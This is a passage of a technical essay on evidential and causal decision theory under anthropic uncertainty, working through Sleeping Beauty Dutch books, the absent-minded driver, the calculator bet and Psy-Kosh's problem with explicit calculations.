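The general theorem is that, in a single-player game tree, every policy with the highest prior value is an equilibrium of EDT with generalised double halving. A policy is such an equilibrium if, at every information set that it reaches with positive probability, no other distribution over the options has a higher conditional value, given what the policy does elsewhere. Tewolde and colleagues credit the theorem to a 2022 working paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer.

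The theorem follows from the proof above. If a policy has the highest prior value, no change at a single information set can raise V, and if the policy reaches that set with positive probability, no such change can raise C either. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that a policy is an equilibrium if and only if its distribution at each information set maximises the prior value, given what it does at all the others. It is as though a separate player controlled each information set and all the players received the same payoff.

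The agent has to be able to randomise for this to work. In the game above, an agent whose policy is to go centre and then choose X gets a payoff of zero. Switching to left every time or to right every time would also give zero, so an agent that considered only definite options would see no reason to leave centre. Only a mixture does better. An agent that goes left or right with equal probability has a 1/4 chance of going left and then right, which gives an expected payoff of 5/4.

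The theorem also assumes that the agent's choice at one information set is not evidence about its choice at another. This assumption can fail when two situations look different but call for the same reasoning. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, uses such a situation to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one and that together lose money whatever happens. He argues that EDT agents accept these bets whether they are halfers or thirders. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a halfer who follows EDT avoids Dutch books in every version of Sleeping Beauty.

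### One information set at a time

The converse of the theorem is false, because an equilibrium may have a prior value well below the highest possible. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives an example. An agent chooses left or right, forgets its choice, and chooses again at a second information set. It receives 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times, and nothing otherwise.

Going right twice is best, but going left twice is also an equilibrium. At each set, going left is best if the agent assumes that it goes left at the other, so it would have to change both choices at once to gain anything. Going left twice would still be an equilibrium if the 2 were raised to a million, so an equilibrium can be worse than the best policy by any amount.

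Selection bias does not cause this failure, because every path visits both information sets, so p is 1 and C equals V throughout. An agent that ranked its options by prior value but changed its policy at only one information set at a time would get stuck in the same way. CDT has a similar gap. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves that a policy with the highest prior value must agree with CDT and SIA, but that such agreement does not guarantee the highest prior value.

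The proof also doesn't cover an agent that ranks whole policies from the middle of a tree. If two policies differ before I, they may reach it with different probabilities. This is how the survivors' figures for the trading firms went wrong, even though the firms' tree contains no predictor. The bold and cautious policies differ in a choice made before survival, so they have different values of p. An owner who has survived the year can no longer change that choice, and her later decisions meet the conditions of the proof.

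### Points that the policy never reaches

The formula for C(a) has p in its denominator, so it is undefined when p is zero. The worked example in *Imperfect-Recall Games* is the left-right game with the same payoffs, except that the agent now remembers its first choice. It therefore has separate nodes for its second choice after left and after right. Suppose its policy is to go left with a small probability ε on the first choice and right otherwise, and always to go right on the second.

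At the node after left, this policy yields 0, while going left again would yield 1. Switching therefore gains 1 when evaluated from that node, but only ε when evaluated from the start of the game, because the agent rarely reaches the node. Switching is better in both cases, and the second gain is p times the first, with p = ε.

If ε is zero, the agent never reaches the node, so switching adds nothing to the prior value, and the conditional value of switching is 0/0. A policy of going right first can have the highest prior value even if it prescribes going right after having gone left, where going left again would yield more. The theorem does not rule this out, since it applies only to information sets that the policy reaches with positive probability.

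As ε approaches zero, the conditional gain from switching stays at 1, so we could also use 1 at zero, as if the agent reached the node very occasionally. This works less well when an information set has several nodes. Suppose a room has two doors, and the agent's policy avoids both. An agent in the room would not remember which door it had used, and would have to bet on one, winning 1 if it was right. If it used the left door with a small probability a and the right door with a small probability b, the conditional value of betting on left would be a/(a + b). However small a and b are, this is 2/3 if a is twice b and 1/3 if b is twice a, so there is no single value to use when both are zero.

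*Imperfect-Recall Games* traces the difficulty to division by zero. A policy's prior value, V, is a polynomial in the probabilities that the policy assigns to its options, so it is always defined. The payoffs seen from within the game are ratios of polynomials, and their denominators can be zero when the policy gives some option zero probability. Partly for this reason, the paper evaluates policy changes by their effect on V. It recommends the same for AI systems and teams, but allows that people may care more about how their choices affect their present selves. The recommendation rests partly on the purpose of such systems, and an agent that conditions at a point it has actually reached never has to divide by zero.

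### What brings the bias back

The rankings can differ again if something in the world responds to the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues represent each such thing by a dependence function, which gives the thing's policy for every policy the agent might have. This function is simplest for an exact copy with the same observation, because the copy's policy is always the same as the agent's. The tree can represent the copy as another node in the agent's information set, and the theorem still holds.

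The proof fails for other dependence functions. In one of their examples, an agent that cooperates with probability x has a twin who cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2x² − (4/3)x³. If the twin responded to the agent's policy for some later choice, and the twin's cooperation determined whether the agent got to make that choice, then p would range from 1/6 to 5/6 depending on the policy. Cooper and colleagues can model some dependence functions by adding simulations of the agent to the tree as further nodes.

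The difference can also return if the agent weights paths by the number of observers on them. Let n(z) be the number of times path z visits I. With generalised thirding, the conditional value of option a becomes

C*(a) = Σ n(z) × P(z | π with a at I) × u(z) / Σ n(z) × P(z | π with a at I)

If every path through I visits it the same number of times, n cancels and C* equals C. Otherwise, payoffs on paths that visit I more often get more weight, and the denominator may also depend on the option.

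In Tewolde and colleagues' game, suppose the agent always chooses X at the second information set, and at the first goes left with probability q and right with probability 1 − q. Its prior value is 5q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5. Weighting by visits gives 10q(1 − q)/(1 + q), which is highest at q ≈ 0.41. An agent that maximized this weighted value would go left too rarely, and its prior value would fall from 1.25 to about 1.21.

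If an agent never visits the same information set twice on one path, n(z) is 1 on every path through I. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the two belief rules then coincide and that EDT and CDT have the same equilibria. The walker can therefore decide about her umbrella without choosing between the halfer and thirder positions.

Weighting by visits can lead to the best choice when the agent follows CDT. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) considers versions of Sleeping Beauty in which each act adds its own amount to the payoff, whatever Beauty does on her other wakings, and has no effect on how often she wakes or what she knows. He proves that a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her prior value in these games, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes fails to. A CDT agent counts only an act's effect on the present waking, so it needs the extra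 weight to account for the others. An EDT agent already counts its choice's effects on every waking where it has the same observation, so the extra weight makes it count them again.

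## What happens when several copies make the same observation?

An EDT thirder counts her wakings twice, which can lead her to choose an option with a lower prior value. In an example from Conitzer, Beauty chooses left or right each time she wakes. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, right pays 2 if it landed tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. She wakes once on heads and twice on tails, so always choosing left has a prior value of ½ × 5 = 2.5, and always choosing right has a prior value of ½ × 2 × 2 = 2.

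On waking, an EDT thirder gives heads a probability of 1/3 and tails 2/3. She values left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, so she chooses right. This double counts the second tails waking, which raises the value of right both by making her more confident of tails and by doubling what she expects to win if the coin landed tails.

### Counting the copies zero, one or two times

We can see how much the double counting matters by replacing the 5 in Conitzer's example with an unknown amount h. Left has the higher prior value whenever h is more than 4. Four kinds of agent would calculate as follows on waking.

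| Agent | Value of left | Value of right | Chooses left if h is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | h/2 | 1 | 2 |
| EDT halfer | h/2 | 2 | 4 |
| CDT thirder | h/3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| EDT thirder | h/3 | 8/3 | 8 |

The CDT halfer gives the second tails waking no weight, because it affects neither her credence in tails nor the payoff she attributes to her act. The EDT halfer counts it in the payoff and the CDT thirder counts it in her credence, so both agree with the prior value. The EDT thirder counts it in both places, so the threshold h must reach before she chooses left is twice as high as it should be.

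The same thing happens whenever an agent has several copies, whether these are its own other wakings or duplicates of it elsewhere. Suppose that every copy that makes observation o decides alike, and that each of them gains x_w by accepting an offer in world w. As before, N_w(o) is the number of copies in w that make the observation. Then

prior value of accepting = Σ_w P(w) × N_w(o) × x_w

An agent that updates by SIA first multiplies each P(w) by N_w(o). Apart from a constant that rescales the probabilities, its value for accepting is

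Σ_w P(w) × N_w(o)² × x_w

The number of copies now appears squared. A charity would make the same mistake if it estimated the average amount raised per town by asking every volunteer for their town's total and averaging the answers. Suppose one town has one volunteer, another has nine, and each volunteer raises $10. The towns have raised $10 and $90, an average of $50. But nine of the ten volunteers answer $90, so the average answer is $82. Having more volunteers increases both a town's total and its share of the answers.

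### The calculator bet

In the calculator bet, a case from online discussions of updateless decision theory, every world has the same number of copies, and the error is still large. An agent gives a probability of 50 per cent to a mathematical statement X that it cannot check by hand. Its calculator gives the wrong answer at random 1 per cent of the time and the right answer otherwise. The calculator displays "true". Someone then offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false.

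An agent with no copies would be 99 per cent confident of X and would turn the bet down, because 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01. Four assumptions change the result:

- The agent is impartial. It cares about the total winnings of all its copies, not about its own share.
- The universe is so large that it contains N copies of the agent, each with the same statement and the same kind of calculator. Every copy whose calculator displays "true" receives the same offer.
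- The agent treats uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty, so it gives X a probability and revises it in the light of evidence.
- The agent conditions on what its calculator displays, and only then compares its options by EDT.

Since X is a mathematical statement, it is true for all the copies or false for all of them. Their calculators, however, go wrong independently. If X is true, about 0.99N copies see "true", and if X is false, about 0.01N do. The agent takes its own choice as settling what all of these copies choose. If they accept and X is true, they win $0.99N in total. If they accept and X is false, they lose 0.01N × $1,000 = $10N. Having updated, the agent calculates

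0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N ≈ 0.88N

Refusing is worth nothing, so the agent accepts. Before any calculator displays an answer, the policy of betting on "true" is worth

0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N ≈ −4.5N

If the copies applied this policy to many statements, half of them true, they would lose about $4.50 per copy per statement.

We can measure the error by how much the agent would risk to win $1. If the possible loss is L dollars, the bet is worth taking by prior value when 0.99 is more than 0.01 × L, so L must be below $99. The updating agent accepts when 0.99² is more than 0.01² × L, so it will risk anything up to 99² = $9,801. It bets as though X were about 99.99 per cent likely. That would be the right probability if two independent calculators had both displayed "true", but the agent has consulted only one.

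SIA and wide-class SSA both lead to this result. With all N copies in the reference class, N_w(o)/N_w is 0.99 if X is true and 0.01 if it is false, the same ratio that SIA gives. Minimal-reference-class SSA avoids the error. At least one of so many copies will see "true" whether or not X is true, so an agent that follows this rule rules out neither possibility and keeps its credence in X at 50 per cent. Its conditional value is then −4.5N, the same as the prior value, so the agent refuses. The drawback is that it still thinks X is no more likely to be true than false after reading "true" on a calculator that is right 99 times out of 100.

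### A defence of the second count

One commenter on the calculator bet argued that the agent should accept, and that counting the copies again is justified because the agent's decision also affects how many copies bet along with it. If X is true, 0.99N copies win and none lose, since the copies whose calculators wrongly display "false" are not offered the bet.

The commenter compares this with a case in which every copy bets on whatever its own calculator displays. Whether or not X is true, 0.99N copies then win $1 and 0.01N lose $1,000, for a total of −$9.01N. The agent should therefore refuse the bet, whatever its credence in X. When the copies can bet only on "true", the total depends on X, so the agent has reason to care how likely X is.

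The commenter is right that the number of winners and losers belongs in the payoff. An agent that cares about total winnings has to multiply by 0.99N in one case and by 0.01N in the other, and the prior value does this too. The agent's calculation would be correct if its confidence in X came from another source. Suppose a mathematician had told all N copies, before they used their calculators, that X was 99 per cent likely to be true. The policy of betting on "true" would then have a prior value of 0.88N, and the agent should accept.

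In the actual case, though, the copies started with a credence of 50 per cent. The agent's 99 per cent comes from the same display that determines how many copies are betting. Anyone who defends the bet therefore has to hold both that the copies are real and that an agent should use its current credence in this calculation, wherever that credence came from, even if it would have paid beforehand to stop itself from doing so.

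Another commenter suggested that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to repeat whatever earned it a reward, could produce the same error. Suppose many identical learners share a reward based on their total winnings, and in each round the offer goes either to all those who saw "true" or to all those who saw "false". When the bet wins, 99 per cent of the learners have just taken it and are rewarded for doing so, but when it loses, only 1 per cent have just taken it and are penalised. Training would then favour betting even though betting loses money on average. This argument is untested.

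### Psy-Kosh's problem

The calculator bet needs an enormous universe, but the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh found a similar reversal among a few ordinary people. Psy-Kosh's comment, *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, responds to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's problem, an experimenter looks up a binary digit of pi that the agent does not know. If the digit is 1, the experimenter creates 18 copies of the agent in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0, the experimenter creates 2 in green rooms and 18 in red rooms. The experimenter then asks every copy in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. The experimenter does this only if they all say yes.

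A copy that wakes in a green room and updates by SIA is 90 per cent confident that the digit is 1. If it cares about all the copies equally, it values saying yes at

0.9 × (18 × 1 − 2 × 3) + 0.1 × (2 × 1 − 18 × 3) = 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = 5.60

Before the experiment, the policy of saying yes in a green room is worth 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 52 = −20. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to think that an agent would change itself to stop updating on such observations.

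He used a digit of pi so that only one of the two outcomes would be real. One commenter pointed out that if the experimenter used a quantum coin instead, and the many-worlds interpretation were true, there would be forty copies, twenty in each branch. A copy that cared about all forty would add the totals from both branches, get 12 − 52 = −40, and refuse, however confident it was about which branch it was in.

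Psy-Kosh's comment replaces the copies with twenty people, who can meet beforehand to agree on a strategy. A bucket contains either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse. Each person draws a marble without looking and keeps it, and everyone with a green marble votes on the same offer. The numbers are the same as before, but nobody has been copied and nobody's existence is in doubt. In the thread that follows *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, a respondent who had first misread the procedure agreed that the two problems looked equivalent. The respondent also agreed that someone with a green marble should be 90 per cent confident that the bucket was mostly green.

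A later LessWrong post, *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*, reduces the group to ten people who all want to help children in Africa. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. On heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a "decider", and on tails, nine do. Each person learns only whether he or she is a decider, and each decider then says yes or no. If they all say yes, the organiser gives a charity $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say no, the charity gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

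Suppose the ten discuss this beforehand. A policy of saying yes is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = $550 and a policy of saying no is worth $700, so they should agree to say no. But someone who learns that she is a decider should become 90 per cent confident of tails, because nine of the ten people are deciders if the coin lands tails and only one is if it lands heads. If she assumes the other deciders will answer as she does, saying yes is now worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, while saying no is still worth $700.

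One reply to the post explains why being right nine times out of ten doesn't help the group. If all ten people guess the coin from whether they are deciders, nine of them will be right whichever way it lands. The one who is wrong is the only non-decider on tails and the only decider on heads. So the deciders as a group are wrong half the time, even though each person is wrong only a tenth of the time.

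The reversal also depends on treating one's own answer as evidence of everyone else's. A CDT agent takes the others' answers as fixed. If she expects them to keep their agreement and say no, saying yes would earn $100 on heads and nothing on tails, an average of $10, compared with $700 for saying no, so she has no reason to break the agreement. An EDT agent who expects the others to answer as she does compares $910 for yes with $700 for no and breaks it.

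### Sharing out the responsibility

The error is to count a world's total payoff once for every copy that helps to bring it about. "Double counting" doesn't quite describe this, because in Psy-Kosh's problem the donation does not grow with the number of deciders. Yudkowsky first thought that the copies in his own problem were counting their gains to one another twice, but then found that the same conflict arises for agents that care only about paperclips. Suppose that a unanimous yes from the green rooms creates 1 paperclip if the digit is 1 and destroys 3 if it is 0. Beforehand, saying yes is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. A copy in a green room values it at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. In the calculator bet the total payoff is proportional to the number of copies, which is why the number appears squared.

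The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the copies might divide the responsibility. If the digit is 1, each of the 18 copies in green rooms is responsible for creating 1/18 of a paperclip. If it is 0, each of the 2 copies in green rooms is responsible for destroying 3/2 of a paperclip. Saying yes is then worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1, so the copies refuse. Yudkowsky found the idea distasteful, though he wasn't happy with the alternatives either.

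The same division works in the ten-person problem. Answering yes is worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110 to each decider, and answering no is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140. These are one fifth of the prior values, because five people are deciders on average. Dividing a world's payoff by its number of deciders cancels the extra weight that updating gave to that world, so the ranking always matches the prior one.

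This makes the arithmetic correct, but it isn't obvious why an agent that treats its choice as settling what everyone does should claim only a ninth of the result. EDT evaluates a choice by how good the world would be given that choice, without assigning shares of responsibility.

### When halfing does not help

In Yudkowsky's version, minimal-reference-class SSA would avoid the error, as it does in the calculator bet. Some copy wakes in a green room whatever the digit is, so the rule leaves the odds even. The agent then calculates an expected value of −20 and refuses.

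Psy-Kosh's ten people are different because they can tell themselves apart. When one of them, Alice, hears that she is a decider, she learns that Alice is a decider, which is a fact about the world and not just about her place in it. Halfers and thirders both rule out the worlds where Alice is not a decider. This removes half of the prior probability, most of it from heads, so everyone who updates assigns 90 per cent to tails. We can then use the quantities p, C, R and V to identify what Alice leaves out.

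| Policy of all ten | p | C | R | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| say yes | 0.5 | 910 | 190 | 550 |
| say no | 0.5 | 700 | 700 | 700 |

R is the average donation in worlds where Alice is not a decider. Most of these are heads worlds, where someone else is the only decider and saying yes brings in only $100. Saying yes is $210 better than saying no in worlds where Alice decides, and $510 worse in worlds where she does not. As in counterfactual mugging, her policy has no effect on p but changes R. Here it changes R because the other people reason as she does, not because of a predictor.

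An evidential agent can therefore make two mistakes when others decide as it does. If it cannot tell itself apart from them, it may count their number twice. If it can tell itself apart, it may leave out the worlds in which only the others choose. Minimal-reference-class SSA (halfing) prevents the first mistake but not the second.

### Briggs's Dutch book

Philosophers have built Dutch books around these errors, starting with the case where Beauty cannot tell her wakings apart. As Conitzer recounts, Christopher Hitchcock published one against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, a bookie sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking, he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed heads. If she buys them all, she loses 5 either way, because on tails she buys the losing bet twice.

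A halfer who follows CDT regards all of these bets as fair, and would buy them all if the bookie made each slightly more attractive. A halfer who follows EDT would refuse the waking bet because, if the coin landed tails, she buys it on both days, so it is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 to her. Frank Arntzenius made the underlying point about evidential reasoning in 2002, and Kai Draper and Joel Pust applied it to Hitchcock's bets in 2008. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of halfing, relies on the same distinction and argues that CDT is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem.

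In 2010 the philosopher R. A. Briggs reversed the argument with a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* lists this Dutch book among the main objections to the view it defends. Briggs adds a small sweetener to each bet so that the agent strictly prefers to accept. With a sweetener of $1, Beauty's gains and losses in dollars are as follows.

| | Heads | Tails |
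|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +17 | −14 |
| Monday bet | −19 | +6 |
| Tuesday bet | no bet | +6 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

On Sunday, halfers and thirders agree that heads has probability ½. The Sunday bet is worth ½ × 17 − ½ × 14 = 1.5, so both accept it.

If Beauty is an EDT thirder, she assigns tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes and assumes that on tails she accepts the bet on both days, for a total gain of $12. She values the bet at 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12 ≈ $1.67, so she accepts. She has then accepted every bet and loses $2 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

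An EDT halfer also assumes she would gain 12 on tails, but gives tails a probability of 1/2. She values the waking bet at 1/2 × (−19) + 1/2 × 12 = −3.5 and declines. The CDT thirder declines too. She gives tails a probability of 2/3 but counts only the 6 she would gain at this waking, so she values the bet at 1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × 6 ≈ −2.33.

For the Dutch book to be fair, the bookie must not exploit anything that Beauty doesn't know. Hitchcock has the bookie sleep and wake with her, with the same loss of memory, so that he has to offer the same bet at every waking. Some proposed Dutch books fail this test. In one of them, the bookie sells Beauty a bet on heads at even odds on Sunday, and then, on Monday only, a bet that costs 20 and pays 30 on tails. A thirder seems willing to buy both and lose 5. But if she knows the bookie's plan, she can infer from the second offer that it is Monday. She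 then lowers her credence in tails to one half and refuses the second bet. Briggs's bets don't have this weakness, because Beauty can know the whole plan in advance and an EDT thirder will still accept them.

Briggs also proved a positive result. If Beauty always has the same information when she wakes, neither a CDT thirder nor an EDT halfer can fall victim to a Dutch book. The proof uses the fact that both count each waking once, and so accept a bet under the same condition. If the bet pays X_w at each waking in world w, and Beauty wakes N_w times there, both accept if

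Σ_w P(w) × N_w × X_w > 0

### Two Beauties in white and black rooms

Briggs's proof does not cover cases in which the wakings look different. Conitzer uses this gap to construct a Dutch book against the EDT halfer as well. In one version there are two Beauties, "White" and "Black", named after the colours of their rooms, who share a bank account and want to maximise its balance. They reason in the same way but can't communicate, and neither loses any memories. With probability ¼ only White wakes on Monday, with probability ¼ only Black wakes, and with probability ½ they both wake.

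On Sunday, each Beauty can buy a bet that costs 10 and pays 21 if only one of them wakes. On Monday, each Beauty who is awake can buy a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if both of them are awake. The complete set of bets comes out like this:

| | Only White wakes (¼) | Both wake (½) | Only Black wakes (¼) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's Sunday bet | +11 | −10 | +11 |
| Black's Sunday bet | +11 | −10 | +11 |
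| White's Monday bet | −24 | +9 | no bet |
| Black's Monday bet | no bet | +9 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bets look good to everyone. Together they win 22 or lose 20 with equal probability, so the joint account gains 1 on average.

Now suppose that White wakes. She can rule out the case where only Black wakes, which leaves a probability of 1/3 that she is awake alone and 2/3 that both are awake. Halfers and thirders agree on this, because White wakes exactly once in each of the remaining worlds. If she follows EDT, she takes it that Black would accept whenever White would. Accepting then gains 18 if both are awake and loses 24 if she is alone, so its value is

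2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

White accepts, and Black accepts for the same reason when she wakes. Together they buy every bet in the table and lose 2 in every case. A CDT agent in White's position counts only her own gain of 9, so she calculates an expected value of 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and declines.

Conitzer describes the fault as selection bias. White considers Black's choice only in the world where Black's bet wins. White has ruled out the world where Black wakes alone and loses 24, because White is awake. In the earlier identity, p is ¾, C is 4 and R is −24, so the prior value of accepting the Monday bets is ¾ × 4 − ¼ × 24 = −3. Alice likewise ignores the worlds in which someone else is the only decider.

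Conitzer also explains why the halfer loses her immunity, from the standpoint of a thirder who follows CDT. To such a thirder, the EDT halfer makes two mistakes. She counts the effects of her act once for every situation *like* her own, and she fails to give a world extra credence for every situation in it that is *indistinguishable* from her own. In the original problem these are the same situations, so the mistakes cancel out. White's and Black's situations are alike, but each Beauty knows which she is in. The EDT halfer still counts the effects in both, but the thirder now gives no extra credence either, so only the first mistake remains.

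### Ways out for the halfer

A halfer could try to avoid the bet by using a wider reference class. Suppose White reasons as if she were a random member of the Beauties who are awake. She is the only member if she wakes alone, and one of two if both wake. This halves the weight of the world where both wake and lowers its probability to one half. Accepting is then worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3, so she declines.

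Conitzer's one-person version blocks this escape. Beauty wakes on Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember waking on Monday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday the bookie sells her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin calls for grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin called for the opposite colour. He offers her no bet in a grey room.

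Each possible world now contains exactly two wakings. If Beauty wakes in a white room, three worlds remain possible. One of the two wakings in each is in a white room, so the wider reference class also gives each world a probability of 1/3. In two of the three, Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's. The calculation is the same as White's in the two-person version, and Beauty accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose 2. She could still avoid this loss by leaving grey wakings out of her reference class. Conitzer replies that it is hard to justify leaving them out except by pointing to the bets, and that her credences should not depend on which bets she is offered.

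The other way out is to deny that a choice in a white room is evidence about choices in a black one. Conitzer grants that this could be true in special cases, for example if a brain scan had shown that Beauty uses separate parts of her brain in rooms of different colours. But the book has to work in only one plausible case, and we could just as well suppose the scan showed that the colour of the room doesn't influence her decisions. He adds that we should assume the connection by default. If we see Kim being kind to a person on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we have reason to think the side matters.

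An EDT agent can still take the bet when she is far from sure that her twin will do as she does. Suppose that White's accepting raises the probability that Black would accept by d. If both are awake, accepting gains White 9 for certain and a further 9d on average, relative to declining. The value of accepting is therefore 2/3 × (9 + 9d) − 1/3 × 24 = 6d − 2, which is positive whenever d is more than one third.

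## What if the policy changes how many observers there are?

In Conitzer's bets, coins decided who would wake and in which room, and Beauty's choices couldn't change that. Other policies can change how many observers there are, or how often the agent faces the same decision. SIA and wide-class SSA weight worlds by numbers of observers, so an agent that uses either rule may change its beliefs about the world by choosing such a policy. Its evaluation can then go wrong even if the payoff doesn't grow with the number of copies and so isn't counted twice.

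### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein, who introduced generalised double halving, also devised the best-known example. It drew enough responses to fill a journal symposium, and they sort these responses and reply to them in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997).

A driver leaving a bar has to take the second highway exit to get home. Getting home is worth 4 to him, taking the first exit is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and at the second he will not remember having passed the first. They form one information set, so his policy is a single number c, the probability that he continues at an intersection.

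He takes the first exit with probability 1 − c, takes the second with probability c(1 − c), and passes both with probability c². The prior value of his policy is

V(c) = 0 × (1 − c) + 4 × c(1 − c) + 1 × c² = 4c − 3c²

The slope of this function is 4 − 6c, so it is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he is at an intersection and follows EDT with SIA, so that he weights each path by the number of intersections on it. A path that leaves at the first exit has one intersection and the other paths have two. The total weight is

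1 × (1 − c) + 2 × c(1 − c) + 2 × c² = 1 + c

which is also the number of intersections he expects to reach. His conditional value is

C*(c) = [2 × 4c(1 − c) + 2 × c²] / (1 + c) = (8c − 6c²) / (1 + c)

The conditional value is highest where 3c² + 6c − 4 = 0, which gives c = √(7/3) − 1 ≈ 0.53. Moving from c = 2/3 to this c raises the conditional value from 1.6 to about 1.67 and lowers the prior value from 1.33 to about 1.28.

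This happens because the denominator grows with c, which penalises continuing. The numerator is exactly 2V(c), because the only path with a single intersection has a payoff of zero, so on its own it would be highest at c = 2/3, like V.

Both values equal the chance of being on a path that gets past the first exit, multiplied by the average payoff on such a path, 4 − 3c. From the bar, that chance is c. From an intersection it is 2c/(1 + c), because a driver who gets past the first exit faces the decision twice and one who doesn't faces it once. When c drops from 2/3 to 0.53, the average payoff past the first exit rises by 21 per cent. The chance of getting that far falls by 21 per cent from the bar, but by only 14 per cent from the intersection. The driver worries too little about exiting early because early exits are underrepresented among the moments of decision, just as failed firms are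 in a survey of surviving firms.

### When the driver holds his beliefs fixed

The literature on the driver contains another answer, 4/9, which comes from a different calculation. Suppose he left the bar planning to continue with probability 2/3. At an intersection he should be 60 per cent confident that it is the first, because he reaches the first for certain and the second two times in three. If he keeps this 60 per cent fixed while he reconsiders c, and assumes that he will follow the new c from now on, his expected payoff is

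0.6 × (4c − 3c²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3c)

This is highest at c = 1/3, so he would abandon his plan. The only plan he would want to keep is c = 4/9.

An EDT agent doesn't hold the 60 per cent fixed. The more often he tends to continue, the more likely he is to have already passed the first exit, which is good news. This extra reason to continue raises his chosen probability of continuing from 4/9 to 0.53, closer to the best policy. The four calculations compare as follows.

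| How the driver reasons at an intersection | c | Prior value |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT with minimal-reference-class SSA | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT with SIA | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Fixed beliefs, new c from now on | 4/9 | 1.19 |

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry defended the approach in the first row, arguing that a driver can decide only what to do at the intersection where he is and must take his behaviour at the other as given. Piccione and Rubinstein asked, as an evidential decision theorist would, why a driver who changes his mind at one intersection should not treat this as evidence about what he will do at the next, where the circumstances are identical.

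The evidence can also help the driver. Suppose he cannot randomise. Continuing is then the better plan, since it is worth 1 and exiting is worth 0. If he has planned to continue, he gives each intersection a probability of one half. With this belief fixed, exiting seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he is tempted to exit. Piccione and Rubinstein think the example is most paradoxical in this form. The EDT agent isn't tempted, even if he uses SIA. If he exits, he is someone who exits at any intersection he reaches, so he must be at the first one, where exiting is worth nothing.

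EDT also does better than CDT if we change the payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for passing both. A CDT driver who expects himself to exit sees no reason to continue, since he would then exit at the second intersection and get 0. An EDT driver takes continuing now as evidence that he will continue again, so he continues and gets 2.

The two values of a policy can differ even when the driver has no choice left to make. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that a driver who is committed to c = 2/3 would accept 4/3 at the bar to call off the trip, but would refuse the same offer at an intersection, where he values the trip at 1.6. In between, he has only reached an intersection, as he knew he would. Grove and Halpern showed that the two values are equal if the driver divides each path's probability among the intersections on it. This rule is the generalised double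 halving of the earlier theorem, and it gives the second row of the table.

### Buy and copy

The driver loses about 0.06 by using SIA. A commenter on the calculator bet devised a case called "buy and copy" in which the agent can make its own error almost as large as it likes.

An agent has $10 and cares only about how much money a certain charity receives. It can give the charity the $10 or buy a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $100. The ticket has a prior expected value of $1, so the agent should give the money directly.

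The agent can also make copies of itself cheaply, in whatever state of mind it wants. It considers a policy of buying the ticket and doing nothing more if it loses. If it wins, it gives the $100 to the charity and then makes 1,000 copies of itself in the state of mind it is in now, still wondering whether to adopt the policy.

If the ticket loses, one observer is ever in this state of mind. If it wins, there are 1,001. Under SIA, an agent that adopts the policy should therefore put the probability of winning at

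0.01 × 1,001 / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01 / 11 ≈ 0.91

The policy has a conditional value of about $91, compared with $10 for giving directly, so the agent buys the ticket. The charity receives $100 if the ticket wins, however many copies there are, and the agent counts this sum only once.

If the agent makes k copies when it wins, the conditional value is

100 × (k + 1) / (k + 100)

This equals $10 at k = 10, so eleven copies are enough to make the ticket look better than giving directly. As k grows, the value approaches $100, as though the ticket were certain to win. The prior value is $1 for every k.

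An adherent of SIA can say that most agents in this position are right. If the agent ran the scheme a hundred times and won once, someone would be in that state of mind on 1,100 occasions, and the ticket would be a winner on 1,001 of them. This is the thirder's argument about the proportion of wakings that follow tails, and it is no worse here as an argument about belief. But the charity would have received $100 from the hundred runs, when it could have had $1,000.

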